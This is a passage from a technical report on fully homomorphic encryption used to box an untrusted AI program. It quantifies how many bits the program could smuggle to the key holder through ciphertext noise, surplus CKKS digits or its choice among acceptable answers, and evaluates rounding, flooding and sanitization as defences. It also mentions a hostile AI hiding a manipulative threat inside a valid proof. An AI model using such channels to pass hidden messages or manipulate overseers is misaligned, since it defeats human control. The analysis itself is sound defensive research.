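Rounding removes just over half of the total, and the remaining 29 kB is the permitted answer. If the application uses only one slot, releasing that slot alone reduces the total to 14 bits.

The device also has to limit the digits before the point, because a CKKS number can be very large and rounding the fraction wouldn't remove a message stored in the whole-number part. Mu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a modulus of up to 480 bits with a scale of 2⁵⁰ in *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption*. If an output ciphertext kept that whole modulus, each number would have room for about 430 bits before the point. A program could add 16 times a secret whole number to its answer, and the key holder could divide by 16 to separate the two.

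Rounding to a fixed number of significant digits is also risky, because the program could send information through the position of the decimal point. For example, 0.731 and 0.0000731 both have three significant digits. In double-precision format, the exponent alone has about 2,000 possible values, so it can carry about 11 bits per number. The device can avoid both problems by releasing a k-bit whole number for each slot and treating anything out of range as a refusal.

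### Does CKKS decoding already remove the noise?

Mu and colleagues study how hardware faults corrupt encrypted computations. In their introduction to CKKS, they write that dividing by the scale Δ during decoding "effectively truncates the low-bit noise term". If that were true, ordinary CKKS software would already do some of the rounding that a box needs.

Their own formula contradicts this, since the decoded message, m + e/Δ, still contains the noise e. In the earlier example with the two encrypted 1s, dividing the phase, 7,003,009, by the scale, 1,000,000, only moved the decimal point. The result, 7.003009, kept every digit of the phase.

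The decryption formula in Ko's textbook divides the phase by Δ and rounds the result to the nearest multiple of 1/Δ. The phase is a whole number, so the result is already such a multiple and the rounding doesn't change it.

Experiments also show that the low-order digits survive. Narasimhan describes a hospital that sends encrypted queries to a laboratory's secret linear model. With five queries, the hospital recovered the model's four weights and its constant to within 1.2 × 10⁻¹³, or about 43 binary places. Li and Micciancio's key-recovery attack also depends on the noise surviving decoding, because it needs the exact phase.

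The mistake doesn't affect Mu and colleagues' main results. They flipped single bits during encrypted operations, and about 22% of the flips silently corrupted the output, usually by huge amounts. Small encryption noise plays little part in errors of that size. But a box designer who relied on their description of decoding would leave all the surplus digits in place.

### Three places to round

The decryption device is the simplest place to round. It holds the key, decrypts the ciphertext, discards imaginary parts and unused slots, and releases the rounded numbers. This limits how much any sender can pass, including software that has tampered with the ciphertext. The limit holds only if the key holder sees nothing but the device's output. Anyone with the key and the ciphertext can compute the raw phase on another computer, and anyone who can change the device's software can compute it on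 the device.

Some systems have no trusted device. In HE-OFT, the jointly trained classifier described earlier, a group of organizations converts each encrypted answer so that the person who asked can decrypt it with their own key. That person can skip the rounding. Kanpak and colleagues note that the answer needs only a few bits, while the scale is 2⁴⁵. The recipient therefore gets roughly 40 bits that the application doesn't need, although added noise obscures some of them.

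The evaluator can also round before the ciphertext reaches the key holder, either by computing a rounded answer under encryption or by shrinking the numbers that make up the ciphertext. Both methods work without the key and affect what appears in the raw phase. Either works only if the key holder never gets the ciphertext from before the rounding.

| Where the rounding happens | Senders it limits | Key holders it limits | What can still get through |
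|---|---|---|---|
| In the decryption device | All | Those who see only the device's output | k bits per slot, including the answer |
| On the ciphertext, with a smaller modulus | All, but software that acts afterwards can fill the remaining room | All | The answer and a smaller range of noise |
| Under encryption | The encrypted program, but not software that acts afterwards | All | The answer and the noise of the last operations |

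A careful designer would combine them, so that the box doesn't depend entirely on the device.

### Switching to a smaller modulus

To switch from a modulus q to a smaller modulus p, the evaluator multiplies every number in the ciphertext by p/q and rounds the result to a whole number. This shrinks the phase by the same factor, so the message keeps the same position relative to the modulus while most of the noise disappears.

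The first toy ciphertext had q = 64, a = (23, 41, 50) and b = 44, with message 2 and noise 3. To switch to p = 16, we divide by 4 and round, which gives a = (6, 10, 13) and b = 11. With the key (1, 0, 1), the phase is 11 − 19 = −8, or 8 modulo 16. The scaling factor is now 4, so the message is still 2, but the noise is 0. Each message had 16 possible phases before the switch and has 4 afterwards, so the noise can now carry at most 2 bits of hidden data, down from 4.

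In the BFV example, the modulus had 174 bits and the message 17, which left at most 157 bits of noise per coefficient. Switching to a 40-bit modulus lowers that ceiling to

40 − 17 = 23 bits.

The k-bit limit applies to the phase, which now has only 2⁴⁰ possible values. Across all 8,192 coefficients, the ceiling falls from 1,286,144 bits to 188,416 bits, or about 24 kB.

Software that writes into the noise after the switch can use all 23 bits, but if it writes before the switch, only about 16.5 bits per coefficient get through, because the rounding adds error to its signal. Dishonest software can still write in the random-looking half of the ciphertext, which now has 40 bits per coefficient instead of 174.

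The ceiling can't reach zero, because rounding the ciphertext adds noise. Switching the toy ciphertext to p = 8 gives a = (3, 5, 6) and b = 6, rounding 5.5 up. The phase is 6 − 9 = −3, or 5 modulo 8. With a scaling factor of 2, that decodes to 2.5, halfway between 2 and 3, so the switch has made the answer ambiguous.

The size of this noise depends on the key. Bossuat, Costache and colleagues, in *Practical q-IND-CPA-D-Secure Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, treat each rounding error as evenly spread between −½ and ½, which gives it a variance of 1/12. Decryption adds or subtracts one such error for every nonzero entry of the key, plus one for b. If h entries are nonzero and each is 1 or −1, the standard deviation of the new noise is

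√((1 + h)/12).

For a secret key with 8,192 entries, two thirds of them nonzero, the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 21. To keep the failure rate below 2⁻¹²⁸, the decoding boundary must be at least 13.1 standard deviations away, or about 280. The message therefore needs a scaling factor of at least 560, which requires a 27-bit modulus. Even with this minimum modulus, the phase can hold 10 bits of noise per coefficient.

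Switching the TFHE ciphertext that holds the arbiter's verdict to a 13-bit modulus could reduce the maximum number of bits the noise can carry from 59 to 8. This assumes Zama's default message format, a key with about 1,000 nonzero entries and little noise before the switch. Under those conditions, 13 bits would be enough for correct decryption.

Rounding removes much more of an encrypted program's signal than these ceilings suggest, because the program can only make the noise wider or narrower. Suppose it sends a 1 by widening the BFV noise to a standard deviation of 2¹³⁰. Switching to 40 bits divides that by 2¹³⁴, leaving 1/16. The rounding noise is more than 300 times as large, so the total width changes by only about 0.0004%. If the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, the key holder would need more than three million ciphertexts carrying the same bit to reduce the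 measurement error to the size of that change. But noise with a standard deviation of 2¹⁴⁵ would shrink only to 2,048, which is still easy to detect, so the designer still has to limit the noise that the worst program can produce.

Modulus switching has a different effect in CKKS, where it is called rescaling. *Modular Reduction in CKKS* describes rescaling as subtracting a remainder from the ciphertext to get an approximate division. *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020) explains that modulus switching in BGV preserves the message and controls the noise, while rescaling in CKKS removes the lowest bits to maintain precision. If the evaluator rescales once more without compensating for the smaller scale, it removes surplus digits as well as noise.

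In the example with 16,384 slots, the rounding noise after such a step has a standard deviation of about 5,500 in each slot, in units of 1/Δ. To keep 10 accurate bits with a margin of eight standard deviations, the scale must be at least 90 million, or just over 2²⁶. At that scale, the program's surplus falls from 15 bits per slot to about 2, or from 245,760 bits per ciphertext to about 32,000. The evaluator can divide only by a factor of the modulus, so the designer has to include a prime of the right size in the modulus from the start.

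Random noise could hide what remains after rounding or truncation, but Choe, Kim and colleagues (2025) say in *Leveraging Discrete CKKS to Bootstrap in High Precision* that this may require 80 bits of precision or more, while the computation itself often needs only about 20.

### Values beside a rounding boundary

Suppose the device rounds to three decimal places. The program can make the noise determine the last released digit by outputting 0.7315, which the device releases as 0.732 if the noise is slightly positive and 0.731 if it is slightly negative.

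This doesn't break the k-bit limit, and the program could have chosen either digit directly. But if the arbiter approves 0.731 and the device releases 0.732, the released value again differs from the approved one. Publishing the digit could also help outsiders find the key, just as decryption failures can. Bossuat and colleagues, who study rounding as a defence against key recovery, point out that for any rounding function, an attacker can choose a value for which noise changes the result.

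For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a value at distance d from a boundary crosses it with probability

½·erfc(d/(σ√2)),

where erfc is the complementary error function, which gives the area in the tails of a bell curve.

| Distance from the boundary | Chance that noise changes the result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1σ | 16% |
| 2σ | 2.3% |
| 4σ | 1 in 32,000 |
| 8σ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

A value midway between two boundaries, each 8σ away, has a total risk of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of crossing one of them. A box that released 16,384 such values every second would produce one wrong digit about every 1,500 years. Increasing the distance to 14σ loses less than one more bit of precision and reduces the risk to about 2⁻¹⁴⁵.

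Some values also fall near a rounding boundary by accident. In the 16,384-slot example, the noise had a standard deviation of 2⁻²⁸ and the rounding step was 2⁻¹⁰. If the answers fall at random between boundaries, noise changes a released digit in about one ciphertext in 20.

The forum thread *Noise in CKKS -> FHEW scheme switching* shows this happening in OpenFHE. A program repeatedly converts the same list of CKKS numbers to FHEW, which accepts only whole numbers. Most entries come out the same each time, but one is sometimes 0 and sometimes 131,071, which is −1 modulo 131,072. The advice in the thread is to keep the CKKS values close to whole numbers before converting them.

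### Forcing values onto a grid

Rounding is reliable when every exact result is a multiple of the rounding step, because each result then lies midway between two rounding boundaries. Bossuat and colleagues therefore allow only circuits that meet this condition. They make the step at least twice as large as a bound on the noise, and prove that released results help an attacker only if the noise exceeds that bound. In their tests, CKKS results were accurate to between 20 and 45 bits on average, so a designer who needs 10 bits has plenty of room for a step that large.

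A boxed program might output anything, so the evaluator has to force its values onto the grid under encryption. Drucker, Moshkowich and colleagues (2022), in *BLEACH*, developed ways to clean errors from CKKS values that are supposed to be bits or whole numbers. For a bit, the evaluator can repeatedly apply the polynomial

3x² − 2x³.

A starting value of 0.2 becomes 0.104, 0.030, 0.0027 and 0.00002 over the first four rounds, and a fifth leaves an error of about 10⁻⁹. Values near 1 approach 1 in the same way. Bossuat and colleagues ran seven rounds on values within 0.2 of 0 or 1, using a circuit 14 multiplications deep. The results matched the correct bits to between 31 and 45 binary places, depending on the scale and the key.

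Cleaning removes both surplus digits and earlier noise, because it turns a small error e into about 3e². An error of 2⁻²⁵ shrinks to about 3 × 2⁻⁵⁰, well below the noise that cleaning adds. For numbers with more than one bit, the evaluator can extract the bits it wants to keep, clean each one and recombine them. *A unified toolkit for advanced arithmetic in FHE* (Rovida, 2026) gives a method for extracting individual bits that is very efficient for numbers of up to 8 bits.

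A hostile program can get round the rounding polynomial by outputting values near 0.5. The polynomial leaves 0.5 unchanged, and each round multiplies a small distance from 0.5 by about 1.5. After seven rounds, 0.500001 becomes about 0.500017, so the key holder can still read a message in the low-order digits. A different polynomial wouldn't solve the problem, because CKKS circuits compute polynomials and polynomials are continuous. Any polynomial that sends 0.2 to 0 and 0.8 to 1 must send some value in between to 0.5.

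More rounds would help, because the program can't predict the noise that pushes its value away from the middle. But if that noise is about 2⁻⁴⁰, moving a typical value close to 0 or 1 takes about 65 rounds, which means 130 multiplications in a row and several bootstrappings.

Converting the output to TFHE or FHEW is more reliable, because the designer can fill the bootstrapping table with grid points only. A value near a boundary may still round to either adjacent grid point, but never to anything between them. In the OpenFHE example, the unstable entry came out as −1 or 0, never as a fraction. As with decryption failures, the arbiter should check this final ciphertext.

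## How much do added noise and sanitization remove?

Adding random noise a thousand times as wide as the existing noise cuts what 8,192 noise values can carry to less than a hundredth of a bit. Sanitization goes further by processing a ciphertext until its distribution depends only on the value it encrypts. For TFHE, it can reduce the leak to below 10⁻¹⁸ bits per output in about 1.4 seconds. But neither method changes the answer, and neither reliably removes a message that a program has written into the surplus digits of a CKKS result. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations.

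### Drowning the signal

To flood the noise, the evaluator encrypts zero with a large random error and adds the result to the output ciphertext. The message stays the same and the two errors add up. Anyone with the public key can do this.

In the toy scheme, suppose a sender can set the noise to either −1 or 1, which gives the key holder one readable bit. The evaluator then adds a random whole number from −5 to 5. The total lies between −6 and 4 for the first signal and between −4 and 6 for the second, so the message still decodes correctly. Any total from −4 to 4 is equally likely under both signals, so it gives the key holder no information. Only −6, −5, 5 and 6 identify the signal, and the total is one of these 2 times in 11. The channel now carries 2/11 of a bit, or about 0.18 bits, and the statistical distance between the two signals is also 2/11.

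Kluczniak uses a general rule called the smudging lemma. If the evaluator adds a uniform random number between −B₂ and B₂, a shift of up to B₁ changes the distribution by a statistical distance of at most about B₁/B₂.

A bell curve hides more than a flat distribution of similar width, because it has no sharp edge beyond which a value gives the signal away for certain. Let B be the largest existing noise and S the standard deviation of the added Gaussian noise. Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise then limits each coefficient to

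½·log₂(1 + B²/S²) bits.

When S is much larger than B, this limit is about 0.72·B²/S². It applies to every sender that acts before the flooding, including software that sets each noise value exactly, even if the key holder knows all the errors in the inputs. As with decryption failures, B has to be large enough to cover the worst program.

The table applies the formula to a ciphertext with 8,192 coefficients.

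| Width of the added noise | Most bits any earlier sender can pass | Bits if the program can only widen its noise | Statistical distance between two opposite signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4,096 | about 340 | almost 1 |
| 8B | 92 | 0.2 | almost 1 |
| 2¹⁰·B | 0.006 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.07 |
| 2²⁰·B | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻²² | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2⁴⁰·B | 5 × 10⁻²¹ (about 2⁻⁶⁷) | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The third column describes an encrypted program that varies the standard deviation of its noise between 0 and B but doesn't control the sign. The key holder can detect this only as a rise in total variance from S² to S² + B². The leak falls with the fourth power of S, so doubling the added noise divides it by about 16. A designer shouldn't rely on this column, because a key holder who has learned the errors from an earlier run knows the signs, and the second column then applies.

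For the last column, the sender sets every noise value to B for one signal and to −B for the other. The distance between the signals falls only in proportion to B/S, while the number of bits falls in proportion to (B/S)².

That square law depends on the noise being Gaussian. If the noise is uniform between −2¹⁰·B and 2¹⁰·B, each coefficient has a 1 in 1,024 chance of revealing its signal, which happens when the total falls near either end of the range, as in the toy example. Across 8,192 coefficients this adds up to 8 bits, more than a thousand times the Gaussian figure.

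### Why cryptographers ask for far more noise

If a designer accepts a total leak of one bit through the noise over a million ciphertexts, Gaussian noise 2¹⁷ times as wide as B is enough, since it limits the leak to 0.34 bits. Circuit-privacy proofs require noise 2⁷⁰ or 2⁸⁰ times as wide as B.

The two standards measure different things. Under the cryptographic standard, an attacker only has to guess one bit, such as which of two programs the evaluator ran. If all million ciphertexts carry the same bit, the key holder can combine them and guess it correctly about 75% of the time. A cryptographer would call the scheme broken, even though it leaks well under one bit of information.

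The flooding bound that Lee and colleagues verified gives a similar result. In this example, it limits the attacker's extra chance of success to 0.35, and the actual gain is about 0.25. Their proof allows adaptive queries, each of which the attacker chooses after seeing the earlier answers. This matters for a box that answers many questions, because the key holder's next question may depend on the last output.

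Statistical distance is also a poor measure of how many bits leak unless it is extremely small. A channel that reveals a megabyte once in 1,000 uses and nothing otherwise has a statistical distance of only about 0.001 from one that never reveals anything, yet it leaks 8,000 bits per use on average. Anyone who has proved only a bound on the distance must allow for this possibility. If the added noise is known to be Gaussian, they can use the capacity formula instead and add much less noise.

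### What it costs in CKKS

Gentry's original definition of circuit privacy requires that a simulator, given only the result, can produce ciphertexts that look like the evaluator's. This definition doesn't suit CKKS, because the decrypted value differs from the exact result by an error that depends on the computation. Kluczniak and Santato therefore define circuit privacy as a guessing game.

1. The attacker receives the random numbers behind the key and the input ciphertexts, and so can work out the key and every input error.
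2. The attacker picks the inputs and two circuits that give the same exact result on them.
3. The evaluator runs one of the two circuits, chosen at random, and returns the output ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which circuit it was.

If the attacker guesses right with probability 1/2 + δ/2, its advantage is defined as δ². The bias is squared because detecting it takes about 1/δ² samples, as with the 51/49 coins. A scheme has λ bits of security if every attacker's running time divided by its advantage is at least 2^λ. A scheme can therefore have 128-bit security even if a fast attacker achieves δ = 2⁻⁶⁴.

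To meet the definition, the evaluator adds a fresh encryption of zero to the output and then Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of

8·√n·2^(λ/2)·T,

where n is the number of coefficients and T is the largest noise that any permitted circuit could produce. Kluczniak and Santato prove that this is enough. Because of the square in the definition, the noise grows as 2^(λ/2) and not as 2^λ, so two more bits of security cost one bit of precision.

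T is the maximum over a class of circuits, and the choice of class can reveal information such as the depth of the computation. This doesn't affect a cryptographic box, because its circuit is public. The designer only has to take the maximum over the values that a program might compute with.

For n = 2¹⁵ and 128-bit security, the formula requires noise about 2⁷⁴·⁵ times as wide as T. By the capacity formula, a ciphertext flooded this heavily can carry about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ bits. Limiting the channel to one bit per million ciphertexts would require a factor of only about 2¹⁷, which saves 57 bits of precision.

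Kluczniak and Santato work out the total noise for machine-learning models with inputs of up to 2¹⁰ in size.

| Depth of the model | Width 1 | Width 8 | Width 32 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5 bits | 87.7 bits | 89.5 bits | 92.5 bits |
| 2 | 97.1 bits | 101.0 bits | 104.6 bits | 110.5 bits |
| 3 | 108.1 bits | 113.5 bits | 118.8 bits | 127.5 bits |

Even the smallest entry is far larger than the standard CKKS scales of 2³⁰ to 2⁵⁸, so the added noise would hide the whole answer. A designer would need a much larger scale, which would require a larger modulus and slow the arithmetic.

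Better analysis can't reduce the required noise by much. Kluczniak and Santato also give an attack that compares powers of x computed in two ways, like the pair of circuits with result B² described earlier. It shows that the added noise must have at least λ/2 bits, minus a term that depends on the size of the messages and of the fresh errors. With noticeably less noise, an efficient attacker gains a larger advantage than the definition allows. But the attack only makes one guess slightly better, without producing a readable message, so it is consistent with a bit budget requiring much less noise.

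### Does encrypting the program help?

A multikey scheme can combine ciphertexts encrypted under different people's keys in one computation, and decrypting the result requires all of those keys. Some cryptographers believed this would make circuit privacy easier to achieve. A server could encrypt its circuit under its own key, run it through a universal circuit (one that can simulate any other up to a given size), and return a partly decrypted result. The server's circuit seems protected already because it is encrypted.

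Kluczniak and Santato call this a myth, and their counterexample is close to the situation in a cryptographic box. One party has a hidden number m, which is either 0 or 1,000. The attacker encrypts the number x = 1,000 and knows the error in that ciphertext, say 3. The circuit computes

m·x − 1,000·m,

which is 0 in both cases. By the noise formula for multiplication, the output contains m times the attacker's error. If the error in m's own ciphertext is 1 and the small multiplication error is ignored, the noise is 3 when m is 0 and 3,003 when m is 1,000. The attacker can read m from the noise although m was encrypted throughout.

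This is the cancellation trick from the two encrypted 1s, used by a reader who knows the error that the secret multiplies. For 128-bit security against it with two parties, Kluczniak and Santato need about 81 bits of noise for one query and 86 bits for 1,024 queries. They need much the same amount for an unencrypted circuit. The noise that each party adds during decryption is what protects the hidden number.

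### The digits that flooding leaves

Circuit privacy in this sense doesn't cover the surplus digits, because the definition compares only circuits with the same exact result. Programs that output 0.7312718 and 0.7308000 have different exact results, so a CKKS scheme can satisfy the definition perfectly and still let the key holder read the message in either output's surplus digits.

Flooding can hide some of the surplus digits, but only until it starts to damage the answer. If the application needs 10 binary places and the designer keeps the noise eight standard deviations inside the rounding boundary, a program can still send about 2 bits per slot, roughly what one extra rescaling leaves. The evaluator therefore has to force the values onto a grid before flooding. The flooding then has to hide only the small errors around the grid values, and making it 2¹⁰ times larger than those errors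 loses 10 bits of precision.

### Flooding in exact schemes

A BFV ciphertext often has plenty of room for extra noise. With 100 bits of noise budget left, the decoding boundary is 2¹⁰⁰ times as far away as the existing noise. The evaluator can add Gaussian noise 2⁹⁶ times as wide as the existing noise and still keep the failure rate far below 2⁻¹²⁸. Even the statistical distance between two opposite signals is then only about 2⁻⁹⁰. This takes one encryption and one addition, but the designer must choose in advance a modulus that leaves this much budget at the end of the computation. Kluczniak mentions that flooding has been used in computations like this, where the evaluator never bootstraps.

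TFHE is fast because its modulus is small, which leaves little room for added noise. Kluczniak estimates what flooding a TFHE ciphertext would require for 80-bit statistical security, meaning a statistical distance of 2⁻⁸⁰. Bootstrapping leaves about 26 bits of noise, so the added noise needs 106 bits and the modulus about 110. The keys would take up 6,278 MB, compared with 399 MB for his own method. Each bootstrapping would also need more than four times as many polynomial multiplications, on polynomials twice as long. The encryption would still fall short of 128-bit security, and fixing that would double the polynomial length again.

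### Washing a ciphertext

Ducas and Stehle (2016), in *Sanitization of FHE Ciphertexts*, replace one huge dose of noise with several small ones. Their algorithm repeats two steps.

1. The evaluator bootstraps the ciphertext, which brings the noise back down.
2. It adds a fresh encryption of zero, whose noise is about as large as the existing noise or moderately larger.

Standard bootstrapping is deterministic, so it wouldn't be enough alone, but it can't make two ciphertexts easier to tell apart. The second step adds noise, which makes them harder to tell apart. The next bootstrapping removes that noise, so it never builds up towards the decoding boundary.

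If one cycle reduces the statistical distance between any two ciphertexts of the same message to at most δ, then k cycles reduce it to at most δᵏ. After the first cycle, the two distributions share at least 1 − δ of their probability, and that shared part stays identical through later cycles. Only the rest, at most δ, can still differ, and each further cycle multiplies it by at most δ. With the toy value of δ = 2/11, two cycles leave a distance of at most 3.3%, and five leave at most 0.02%.

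For years it was unclear how many cycles a real scheme needs. *Eurocrypt 2016 sanitization of FHE* (2016), a blog report on the conference talk, gives about three bootstrappings for the HElib library. Kluczniak reports that Ducas and Stehle suggested between 8 and 16 for FHEW but warned readers to treat the estimate with great caution.

Kluczniak analysed the suggested FHEW parameters in detail and found that they can't work as intended. They use polynomials with 1,024 coefficients, so bootstrapping has to round the phase to one of 2,048 positions. This rounding alone gives the wrong message with probability about 2⁻³³, even with settings chosen to favour correctness over speed. More cycles don't help, because each one bootstraps again and can fail again. He concludes that polynomials of this length or shorter can't give more than 30 bits of statistical security. Many of the fastest TFHE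 parameter sets have used this length.

The method works with 2,048 coefficients. In one of Kluczniak's parameter sets, each cycle achieves a distance of 2⁻¹⁶, so five cycles give 2⁻⁸⁰. In another, each cycle achieves only about 2⁻⁶·⁶, so reaching roughly 2⁻⁸⁰ takes twelve cycles.

### Randomizing the bootstrapping itself

Another approach hides the old noise with a single bootstrapping. During bootstrapping, the evaluator repeatedly multiplies numbers from a ciphertext by encrypted parts of the key. Multiplying by a large number would add too much noise, so the evaluator first splits the number into small digits and multiplies each digit by a separate encryption. The resulting noise is the sum of each digit times the error in the corresponding encryption. Normally the evaluator can split a number in only one way, so the input ciphertext determines the output noise.

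In their 2016 work on circuit privacy, Bourse and colleagues proposed choosing the digits at random. In base 4, the number 13 is normally written as 1 + 3·4, but it is also 5 + 2·4, −3 + 4·4 and 9 + 1·4. If the errors in the two encryptions are 2 and −1, these four choices give noises of −1, 8, −10 and 17. If the evaluator draws the digits from a wide enough bell curve and adds a little more Gaussian noise, the total noise is close to a bell curve whose width no longer depends on the number.

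Their proof covered GSW and gave no concrete parameters. Kluczniak adapted the idea to TFHE and compared it with repeated washing on a laptop processor. The two columns use different kinds of arithmetic and different moduli.

| Method | Whole-number arithmetic | Floating-point arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrapping, no sanitization | 0.14 s | 0.27 s |
| Washing, 5 or 12 cycles | 2.03 s | 7.10 s |
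| Randomized bootstrapping, exact Gaussian digits | 1.36 s | 1.33 s |
| Randomized bootstrapping, rounded Gaussian digits | 1.01 s | 0.91 s |

All the sanitizing rows are for 80 bits of statistical security. Kluczniak's summary gives a range of 0.9 to 1.3 seconds, but the faster times come from drawing random digits from a continuous bell curve and rounding them. His proof requires an exact discrete distribution, so a designer who wants the proven guarantee should expect about 1.4 seconds. Drawing the digits takes more than half of that time, and he expects better software to speed up this step.

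Only the outputs need to be sanitized. The evaluator can run the rest of the computation with ordinary bootstrapping and the same keys, so sanitizing an arbiter's verdict adds only about a second. Sanitizing the earlier text answer, which fills 4,000 ciphertexts, would take about an hour and a half on one processor thread, or less if several machines share the work.

Bourse and Izabachène developed another randomized bootstrapping for TFHE at about the same time. By Kluczniak's account, each bootstrapping needs 612 prepared ciphertexts, and preparing one takes about 45 seconds, for a total of more than seven and a half hours. In their tests, they assumed the preparation was already done and reused a single prepared ciphertext, which brought the time down to between 4.7 and 21 seconds. Kluczniak is describing a competing method, and a faster way to prepare the ciphertexts would change the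 comparison.

Smart and Walter (2025) show that Bourse and Izabachène's technique can also be used for threshold decryption, where several people hold shares of the key and must cooperate to decrypt. This could prevent any one person from decrypting the program in a box. Earlier methods of this type needed a large modulus, but theirs works with TFHE's small modulus.

Current libraries also re-randomize ciphertexts to protect the key. Zama's *Ciphertexts Rerandomization* describes a function that does this to the encrypted inputs before a computation begins, which defends against attackers who use decrypted results to find the key. The function doesn't sanitize the output, but it might still help a box that runs the same encrypted program repeatedly. Adding fresh errors to the program's stored 1s would make what the key holder had learned about the old errors less useful, though it wouldn't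 remove the old errors.

### From statistical distance to bits

Sanitization proofs give a statistical distance, and a box designer wants a number of bits. Suppose the program has a secret of k bits, and the sanitized output is within a distance ε of one that depends only on the answer. Beyond what the answer reveals, the key holder then learns at most

ε·k + (1 + ε)·h(ε/(1 + ε)) bits.

Here h(p) is the binary entropy, −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), which measures the uncertainty about a coin that lands heads with probability p. The bound is a standard limit on how much entropy can differ between two nearby distributions. The first term covers the worst case, in which the whole secret gets through with probability ε, and the second is a small correction.

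For ε = 2⁻⁸⁰ and a secret of 2²⁰ bits (about 131 kB), the first term is 2⁻⁶⁰ and the second is about 2⁻⁷⁴. The next table gives the totals for this secret.

| Statistical distance | Bits per output | Bits in 4,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁶, one washing cycle | 16 | 64,000 |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 0.001 | 3.9 |
| 2⁻⁸⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The bits add up in this way as long as the evaluator draws fresh randomness for every output, even if the program adapts its messages to earlier replies. At 2⁻⁸⁰, a box releasing a million outputs per second would leak at most one bit in about 36,000 years. At 2⁻³⁰, it could leak one bit after about a thousand outputs.

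The first row is far too pessimistic because the bound also covers channels that occasionally reveal everything. A direct calculation for Gaussian flooding gives a much lower figure. With a 48-bit modulus, four possible messages and about 26 bits of noise after the last bootstrapping, one can add Gaussian noise 2¹⁵ times as wide and still keep the failure rate below 2⁻¹²⁸. Each output can then carry at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits, and 4,000 of them about 3 × 10⁻⁶ bits. This takes one addition per output and no larger parameters, so a designer who only needs a bit budget may not need full sanitization in TFHE. The calculation assumes that 26 bits is the worst case and that the other half of the ciphertext reveals nothing.

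### What the guarantees assume

The evaluator must carry out the last step honestly. Ducas and Stehle claim circuit privacy only in the "honest-but-curious" model, where everyone follows the protocol but tries to learn what they can from it. Software that handles the ciphertext after sanitization can write into the noise as freely as before. Software that chooses the supposedly random numbers can hide a message in them, and a key holder who learns those numbers can subtract them to recover the original noise. The evaluator should therefore generate them on a machine that neither the program nor the key holder can influence, and delete them afterwards.

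Some of the guarantees also hold only against readers with limited computing power. The capacity formula strictly requires truly random noise, but software expands a short random seed, perhaps 256 bits, into all the noise it needs. A reader with unlimited power could try every seed, find the one that leaves a sensible message, and undo the flooding.

The random-looking half of the ciphertext raises a similar problem. Kluczniak and Santato's proof treats this half as perfectly uniform once the evaluator has added an encryption of zero. A count of the possible values suggests that this can't be true. Their encryption uses small random numbers with at most about 8 bits of randomness per coefficient, while each coefficient of a CKKS ciphertext can have hundreds of bits, so most values can't occur. A reader with limited computing power presumably can't exploit this, but the proof then no longer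 covers a reader with unlimited computing power. Kluczniak's TFHE method avoids the problem by combining thousands of precomputed encryptions of zero with random weights. Storing them takes an extra 69 or 186 MB, depending on the parameters.

Like ordinary bootstrapping, sanitization can't correct a message that is already wrong, so a signal sent through decryption failures still reaches the key holder as part of the answer. Kluczniak's proof assumes that the noise stays inside the boundary. For whole-number arithmetic, he estimates that the noise in an ordinary bootstrapping output crosses the boundary at the next bootstrapping with probability 2⁻²³⁹ when there are four possible messages but 2⁻⁴⁰ when there are six, a failure rate that a sanitizer with 80 bits of statistical security can't make up for.

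For the same reason, sanitization should come before the arbiter's check, as should the bootstrapping that closes the approval gap. The evaluator should then sanitize the verdict too.

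## What can still be said through the permitted answer?

Even when its output ciphertexts are perfectly sanitized, the program still chooses its answer. If the arbiter would accept M different answers, the program can send up to log₂(M + 1) bits per run, where the extra 1 counts the option of giving no acceptable answer. This can be a single bit or many thousands, depending on the question. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations.

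Sanitization can't reduce the number of bits the program can pass through the permitted answer, because by definition it preserves the message. Different answers still have to decrypt differently, or the encrypted computation would be useless.

### Counting the acceptable answers

This is the k-bit limit on rounding, applied to M + 1 outcomes. But M counts only the answers the arbiter would accept for this question, which may be far fewer than the output can encode.

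Suppose the key holder asks whether a theorem has a proof. If the program can reply yes, no or nothing, it can send up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and it can lie. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a 2022 post on getting useful work out of a hostile AI, describes a stricter arrangement. The AI gives its proof to a checker, which releases one bit for whether the proof is valid and then discards the proof. The AI can send only that one bit, by supplying or withholding a valid proof, and it can't fake a yes. A no doesn't show that the theorem has no proof, since the AI may have refused to help.

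Some problems have only one correct answer, even though it is long. If the key holder asks for the smaller of the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number, the answer may be 1,024 bits long, but the question already determines every bit. The program can only give the answer or withhold it, so again it sends at most one bit. If the arbiter accepts the two factors in either order, the limit rises to 1.58 bits.

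A proof usually has many valid forms. Suppose one uses 50 variables, and the program chooses how to assign 50 names to them. There are 50! possible assignments, so the choice can carry 214 bits. If the proof also contains 1,000 inequalities that the program could write either as x < y or as y > x, they carry another 1,000 bits. Together that is enough for about 150 characters of text, and the arbiter accepts every version because they are all correct.

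| What the key holder asks for | Acceptable answers, M | Most bits per run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a proof exists, with the proof checked and discarded | 1 | 1 |
| The smaller prime factor of a given number | 1 | 1 |
| Yes or no, unchecked | 2 | 1.58 |
| One of ten categories, unchecked | 10 | 3.46 |
| A design with 100 dimensions, each with 1,000 values within tolerance | 10³⁰⁰ | 997 |
| The proof described above | 50! × 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,214 |
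| Any text of 1,000 characters | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ | 8,000 |

Christiano meant this channel when he wrote in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* that "we allow the AI to influence us by choosing which solution to provide". His follow-up post from December 2010, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, points out that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis might also contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the AI more influence.

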